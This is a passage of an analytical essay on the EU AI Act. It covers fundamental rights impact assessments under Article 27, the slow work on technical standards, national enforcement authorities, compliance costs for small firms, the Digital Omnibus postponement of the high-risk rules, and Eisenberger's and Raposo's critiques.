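Before the city first uses the program, it must assess in writing how the program could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. The duty also applies to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private company that sorts job applicants with a high-risk program doesn't have to make the assessment.

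The assessment has six elements. The city might fill them in as follows, with invented figures.

| Element in Article 27 | What the city could write |
|---|---|
| Process in which it will use the system | The program sorts each new application into one of three piles. The pile affects how soon and how thoroughly an official checks it. An official decides every case. |
| Period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years; 20,000 applications a year. |
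| People and groups affected | Applicants and their households, including children. Self-employed people, single parents, disabled people and recent immigrants need particular attention. |
| Specific risks of harm | Wrong sorting of 2% of applications, or 400 a year, with late or refused payments, rent arrears and possible discrimination. |
| Human oversight | Trained officials can overrule the program. A second official reviews every refusal. Officials decide 50 random cases a month without seeing the pile. |
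| Measures if the risks materialise | The head of the benefits office stops the sorting if errors for any group exceed twice the average. Staff reopen affected cases. A complaints desk answers within two weeks. |

The fourth element depends heavily on the vendor. An average error rate of 2% may look tolerable even when the rate for one group is much higher. Suppose that 2,000 of the applicants are self-employed and the program gets 220 of them wrong, but only 180 of the other 18,000. The error rate is then 11% for self-employed people and 1% for everyone else. If the vendor has measured only the average, the city will overlook the problem unless it does its own tests.

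The city must send its results to the market surveillance authority on a questionnaire template that the AI Office is to supply. It must update the assessment when circumstances change, and in similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the vendor. As a public authority, it must also enter a summary in the EU database so the public can learn some of the findings.

Article 27 does not define when a risk is too high. The city may assess the program, find serious risks, describe how it would respond to them and start the program immediately, as long as it complies with the rest of the law. It needs no approval and doesn't have to consult applicants, although the recitals encourage authorities to involve affected groups. The penalties are also weak. In its 2024 wording, the Act's list of EU-wide fines covers breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, and member states may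 decide whether and how far to fine public authorities. Austria already exempts its authorities from fines under the GDPR.

The Digital Omnibus made the assessment easier to write. The GDPR requires a similar document, the data protection impact assessment, when the processing of personal data is likely to be risky. Previously, the new assessment had to complement the older one. Now the city may refer to the relevant parts of the older one or copy them in. This saves work, since both documents cover the same program and the same applicants. But it also makes it tempting to treat fundamental rights as a matter of data protection, when the right most at stake for these applicants may be the right to social assistance.

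### How providers and deployers assess risks in practice

The best evidence on this comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in Vienna. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the researchers interviewed companies that develop AI systems, organisations that use them, and outside experts. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* counts 38 interviews. They took place in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden and covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The researchers also held a few focus groups and interviews with people whose rights such systems affect, but these covered only education, employment and law enforcement, and nobody in the position of the city's applicants took part.

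None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. FRA's German press release, *Hochrisiko-KI* (2025), gives the example of systems that assess children's reading skills, whose providers often fail to consider the right to education. Many providers relied on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA considers this insufficient on its own because overseers may trust the system too much or miss its errors.

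Some interviewees who worked with the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk. A provider can exempt its own system from the high-risk class if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The city's vendor might describe its three piles as mere preparation for the official's decision. FRA wants authorities to read this exception narrowly, because a preparatory step can still influence the result. It also worries that developers may present simple statistical programs, which can discriminate too, as ordinary software that falls outside the Act.

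The 38 interviews, spread over five countries and five fields, are too few to show how common any of this is. They also took place before the duties applied and before the AI Office had produced its questionnaire, so they do not show that self-assessment under Article 27 will fail. The interviewees paid most attention to data protection, where the law has required written impact assessments since 2018, and that duty is probably part of the reason. This is some evidence in favour of self-assessment, since a similar duty for other rights could have a similar effect, especially if the questionnaire covers each right separately.

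Still, writing down a risk doesn't remove it, and a city that has already paid for a program has a reason to find its risks acceptable. A Dutch case shows how much can depend on outside challenges. *Menschenrechtsrisiken in KI Systemen*, a student thesis (Woll, 2026), describes SyRI, which the Dutch government introduced in 2015 to detect benefit fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ordered an immediate stop to the system, partly because it violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed SyRI's risk model, and the court held that this made the system's use impossible to verify.

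Self-assessment can therefore help to protect rights, mainly by forcing the city to write down its assumptions, which an authority or a court can later test. FRA likewise considers self-assessment important but thinks that it works only alongside independent supervisors with enough money, staff and technical support, and with knowledge of fundamental rights. Article 27 guarantees that the city's questionnaire reaches the market surveillance authority but does not require anyone there to examine it or reply.

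## Her lectures: technical standards, national authorities and small firms

Eisenberger lectured on technical standards before the EU proposed a law on AI. The University of Vienna lists a talk in Hanover in January 2019 on standard-setting and living labs, real places that researchers use for experiments. In June 2024 she and Reinhard Klaushofer opened a workshop in Vienna on standards, certification and rule-making by the executive under the AI Act. One talk on the programme was about whether the Act overregulates or protects fundamental rights too little. The best record of her own arguments on these subjects comes from her seminar in Singapore on 13 February 2026.

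### The Singapore seminar

According to the NUS Law flyer, Eisenberger had an hour for the seminar, with fifteen minutes for questions, and lawyers could count it as introductory ("Foundation" level) training.

The abstract, which NUS Law published beforehand, focuses on competition between large and small firms. Its central claim is that the Act's risk-management system "may disproportionately favor Big Tech" over small and medium-sized firms and start-ups. Large companies can more easily pay for compliance, take part in writing standards, and get legal and technical advice. The abstract proposes four remedies but gives no details of them: state-provided digital infrastructure, platforms for sharing knowledge, schemes for pooling talent, and more inclusive governance.

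NUS Law, which hosted the seminar, published a summary two weeks later that is mostly about the structure of EU law. According to the summary, she placed the AI Act within an emerging "digital constitution", together with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the Digital Markets Act for the most powerful of them, and other laws. Her description of the Act as product law that translates rights into technical standards also comes from this lecture. The difficulties she mentioned included complex standard-setting, uneven enforcement capacity and "ongoing political recalibration". She ended by questioning whether such a comprehensive and technical model can balance innovation, market integration and the protection of rights, and compared it with Singapore's more incremental approach.

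"Digital constitution" is a useful phrase for laws that together decide who has power over data and online speech, but it shouldn't be taken too literally. A constitution normally binds the legislature and is hard to change, whereas the European Parliament and the Council rewrote parts of the AI Act within two years of its entry into force.

### How a right becomes a technical standard

Translating rights into standards takes two steps. The legislature took the first when it wrote the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10, for example, obliges providers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights. The second step is to decide which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a difference is tolerable, and the Act leaves much of this to standards bodies.

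The procedure begins with a request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. The national bodies collect comments on it and later vote on the final version. The Commission then checks the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

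Only this publication creates the presumption of conformity under Article 40, which authorities can still rebut. A provider may prove compliance without following the standard, but a small firm without its own specialists will rarely want to take that risk.

Companies send many of the experts who write the drafts, since someone has to pay for their time. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted just over half of JTC 21's 143 members as working for companies or consultancies. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, contributed to the first AI Act standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But it can't vote on the final text, because only the national bodies vote.

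A simple calculation illustrates Eisenberger's point about unequal participation. If a firm with ten employees sends one of them to committee work for a day a week, it gives up 2% of its working time, while a company with 10,000 employees gives up 0.002%. Outsiders also find it hard to follow what the committees do. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

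The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European Parliament's timeline shows that CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The Official Journal published the reference to the first standard, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development that month. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which creates no presumption of conformity.

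EN 18286 is also the easier part of the standardisation work, because it concerns how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Whether engineers can turn equal treatment into something measurable will depend on the standards for data and bias, which JTC 21 has yet to finish.

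People also have to pay to read most standards. DIN (2026) sold the German draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. That is a small sum even for a start-up, but it is odd to have to pay to read a text with legal effect. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

### National authorities and the AI Office

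Under Article 70, each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess AI systems. States had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. Many missed the deadline, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council (Euronews, 2025). Taidi has an interest in the matter because she represents companies that sell such assessments and can't get approval until the authorities exist, but the EU legislature later confirmed the delay.

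Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, considers these national delays more serious than the missing standards. She points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can comply even if there is no standard, but the Act can't work without authorities to enforce it.

Austria missed the deadline too. Its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, RTR, has run an AI service desk since 2024, but the desk gives advice and can't order a company to withdraw a system. The Austrian data protection authority has a clearer role. Its head, Matthias Schmidl, describes two tasks for data protection authorities in *Herausforderungen für DSB durch KI-VO und Datenregulierung*. They protect fundamental rights under Article 77, and they can act as market surveillance authorities under Article 74(8) in sensitive fields such as policing, border control and the courts.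 For those fields, a state must choose its data protection authority or an equally independent body. Schmidl expects enforcement to depend on how well the data protection authorities work with the other market surveillance authorities.

The Digital Omnibus has made this cooperation more important. Equality bodies and similar authorities can no longer use Article 77 to demand documentation directly from a company, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. They now have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents if necessary. An equality body in a country with an understaffed market surveillance authority may therefore wait a long time for evidence, an example of the uneven enforcement that worries Eisenberger.

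At EU level, the AI Office already supervised general-purpose AI models. The Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, also gives it exclusive responsibility for many AI systems built on such models, if the same company or group developed both. It has the same responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

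If a large American company sells a hiring program based on its own language model, the AI Office supervises that company. The Austrian authority supervises a start-up in Graz that builds a rival program on the same model, and it remains responsible for a hospital that buys either program. The start-up may find a nearby authority easier to deal with, but it may also wait longer for answers than its competitor does in Brussels, or get different ones.

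The AI Office can inspect business premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. If a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, the office has four months to announce whether it will act. These powers are considerable, but the office's staffing is uncertain. The amended Act entitles it to "adequate resources" but does not override the EU's budget procedure, so the office is not guaranteed any particular number of inspectors.

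### What compliance costs a small firm

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, which it assumed to cost about €170,000, comply, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the compliance verified. A study the Commission ordered for the proposal estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

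| Cost | Share of €2 million turnover | Share of €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and verification for one system (€9,000–14,500) | 0.45–0.73% | 0.0005–0.0007% |
| Setting up a quality management system (€193,000–330,000) | 9.7–16.5% | 0.010–0.017% |
| Maintaining it for a year (€71,400) | 3.6% | 0.004% |

Even the small firm seems able to bear the cost of a single system, but a quality management system is much harder to afford. If the firm makes a profit of 10%, or €200,000 a year, setting one up would cost roughly a year's profit or more.

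The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. A company with a turnover of €2 billion probably sells more than one high-risk system. If it sold fifty, its cost per euro of turnover for the first item would be one-twentieth of the small firm's, rather than one-thousandth. Many established manufacturers also have a quality management system they can extend. But having one already is an advantage over a start-up, so Eisenberger's claim about compliance costs holds up well.

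Article 62, on which Eisenberger wrote a commentary entry, requires member states to give small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, offer them training, answer their questions and make it easier for them to take part in standard-setting. Fees for third-party conformity assessments must reflect a firm's size, but most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems and so benefit little from this. The AI Office must supply templates and run an information platform, which resembles the second of her four remedies.

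The Omnibus left Article 62 unchanged and added relief elsewhere. Most importantly, Article 63 now allows small and medium-sized firms to set up parts of the quality management system in a simplified form. Previously only microenterprises, with fewer than ten employees, could do so. The firm must have no partner or linked enterprises, so a start-up that has sold a quarter of its shares to a large corporation will generally not qualify. The Commission still has to write the guidelines that will determine how much of the €193,000 a firm can save.

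Some of the new relief also goes to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees. They may now use the simplified form for technical documentation and get priority access to the new EU-level sandbox. This helps them compete with Big Tech, but it gives the smallest firms no advantage over small mid-caps.

Fines are fairer to small firms than compliance costs are. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms and now also small mid-caps. The firm with €2 million in turnover would pay at most €60,000 and the company with €2 billion at most €60 million, which is 3% in both cases.

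Nobody can measure how the high-risk rules affect competition, because they don't apply yet. The GDPR offers a rough precedent. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU and were more likely to drop the small ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

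One argument against Eisenberger's claim is that the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with systemic risk, which few small firms could afford to train. Most small firms also use AI rather than sell high-risk systems. Her claim is therefore strongest for small providers of high-risk systems, a fairly narrow group. The wider problem still matters in Austria, where small and medium-sized firms make up 99.7% of companies and face high legal and administrative hurdles in AI, according to the Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO) paper *Weißbuch regulatorisches KI-Reallabor Österreich*.

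Some of her remedies address the causes better than others. Pooling talent would help directly, for instance if ten start-ups shared one compliance specialist. Inclusive governance could mean giving small firms more influence in standard-setting. State-provided infrastructure, such as computing power, reduces the cost of building an AI system but does little to reduce the cost of proving that it complies.

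### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

When Eisenberger spoke in Singapore, the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal. The Commission had presented it in November 2025 and, according to a Bundestag document, wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The European Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which gave companies more certainty. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

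The rules for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, the date moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. Member states also got an extra year, until August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes.

The delay also increases the number of systems exempt under Article 111. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the recitals, the exemption covers every unit of a type and model if the provider sold at least one before the rules applied. A company that first sells its hiring program to a private employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that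 enters the market in January 2028 must meet all of them. This favours established suppliers, large or small, over newcomers.

The Omnibus also changed the Act's substance. Companies now only have to take measures that support AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. AI used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The Omnibus also largely moved machinery from the Act to the EU's separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements for AI.

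In the recitals, the legislature attributes the postponement mainly to late standards and the late establishment of national authorities. Both resemble difficulties Eisenberger mentioned in Singapore, so the Omnibus largely supports her on the practical side. It doesn't settle her deeper question of whether technical standards can express fundamental rights at all, since a standard may be late only because the committee had too much to do. The legislature also accepted that compliance was a heavier burden than expected and gave small firms some relief. But it didn't change who votes on standards or give people assessed by AI systems a new right to sue.

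### Raposo's criticism

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, criticizes the Omnibus for almost the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026), she argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the Act's faults lie in its design and that the Omnibus mostly bought time. "The Omnibus gives everyone more time to remain uncertain," she writes. She does approve of the new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent.

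Raposo doubts that one set of standards can suit fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. She also expects a shortage of outside bodies qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. She argues that sandboxes offer companies too little in return for close supervision, because participants remain liable for damage and get no tax relief. She also objects that only a few leading developers can judge with confidence whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk. That objection is weaker, since those developers most need to know.

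Her evidence points more to uncertainty than to overregulation. Finished standards and clear responsibilities would solve much of what she describes without lowering any requirements. She also underrates the substantive changes, especially the relief for small firms and the new powers of the AI Office. The extra time has already produced a result, since EN 18286 received its legal effect six weeks after her essay appeared.

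Raposo and Eisenberger agree about small firms. Raposo writes that regulatory uncertainty favours those with enough lawyers, money and time. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, adds that if only well-resourced actors can navigate the rules, the people whom AI systems affect most may be the least able to challenge them. But the two scholars want different changes. Raposo believes that the Act's emphasis on fundamental rights came at the expense of innovation, while Eisenberger thinks that the law regulates too much in some respects and too little in others, above all in enforcing those rights.

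Other critics think the Omnibus went too far. In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, calls the reform a rollback of safeguards before they even apply. It would have preferred guidance, money for enforcement and faster work on standards. If the standards on data and bias are ready by December 2027, they will resolve much of the uncertainty Raposo complains about. AlgorithmWatch's objection will still stand, because people assessed by high-risk systems in the meantime will have waited sixteen months longer for protection than the 2024 Act provided.
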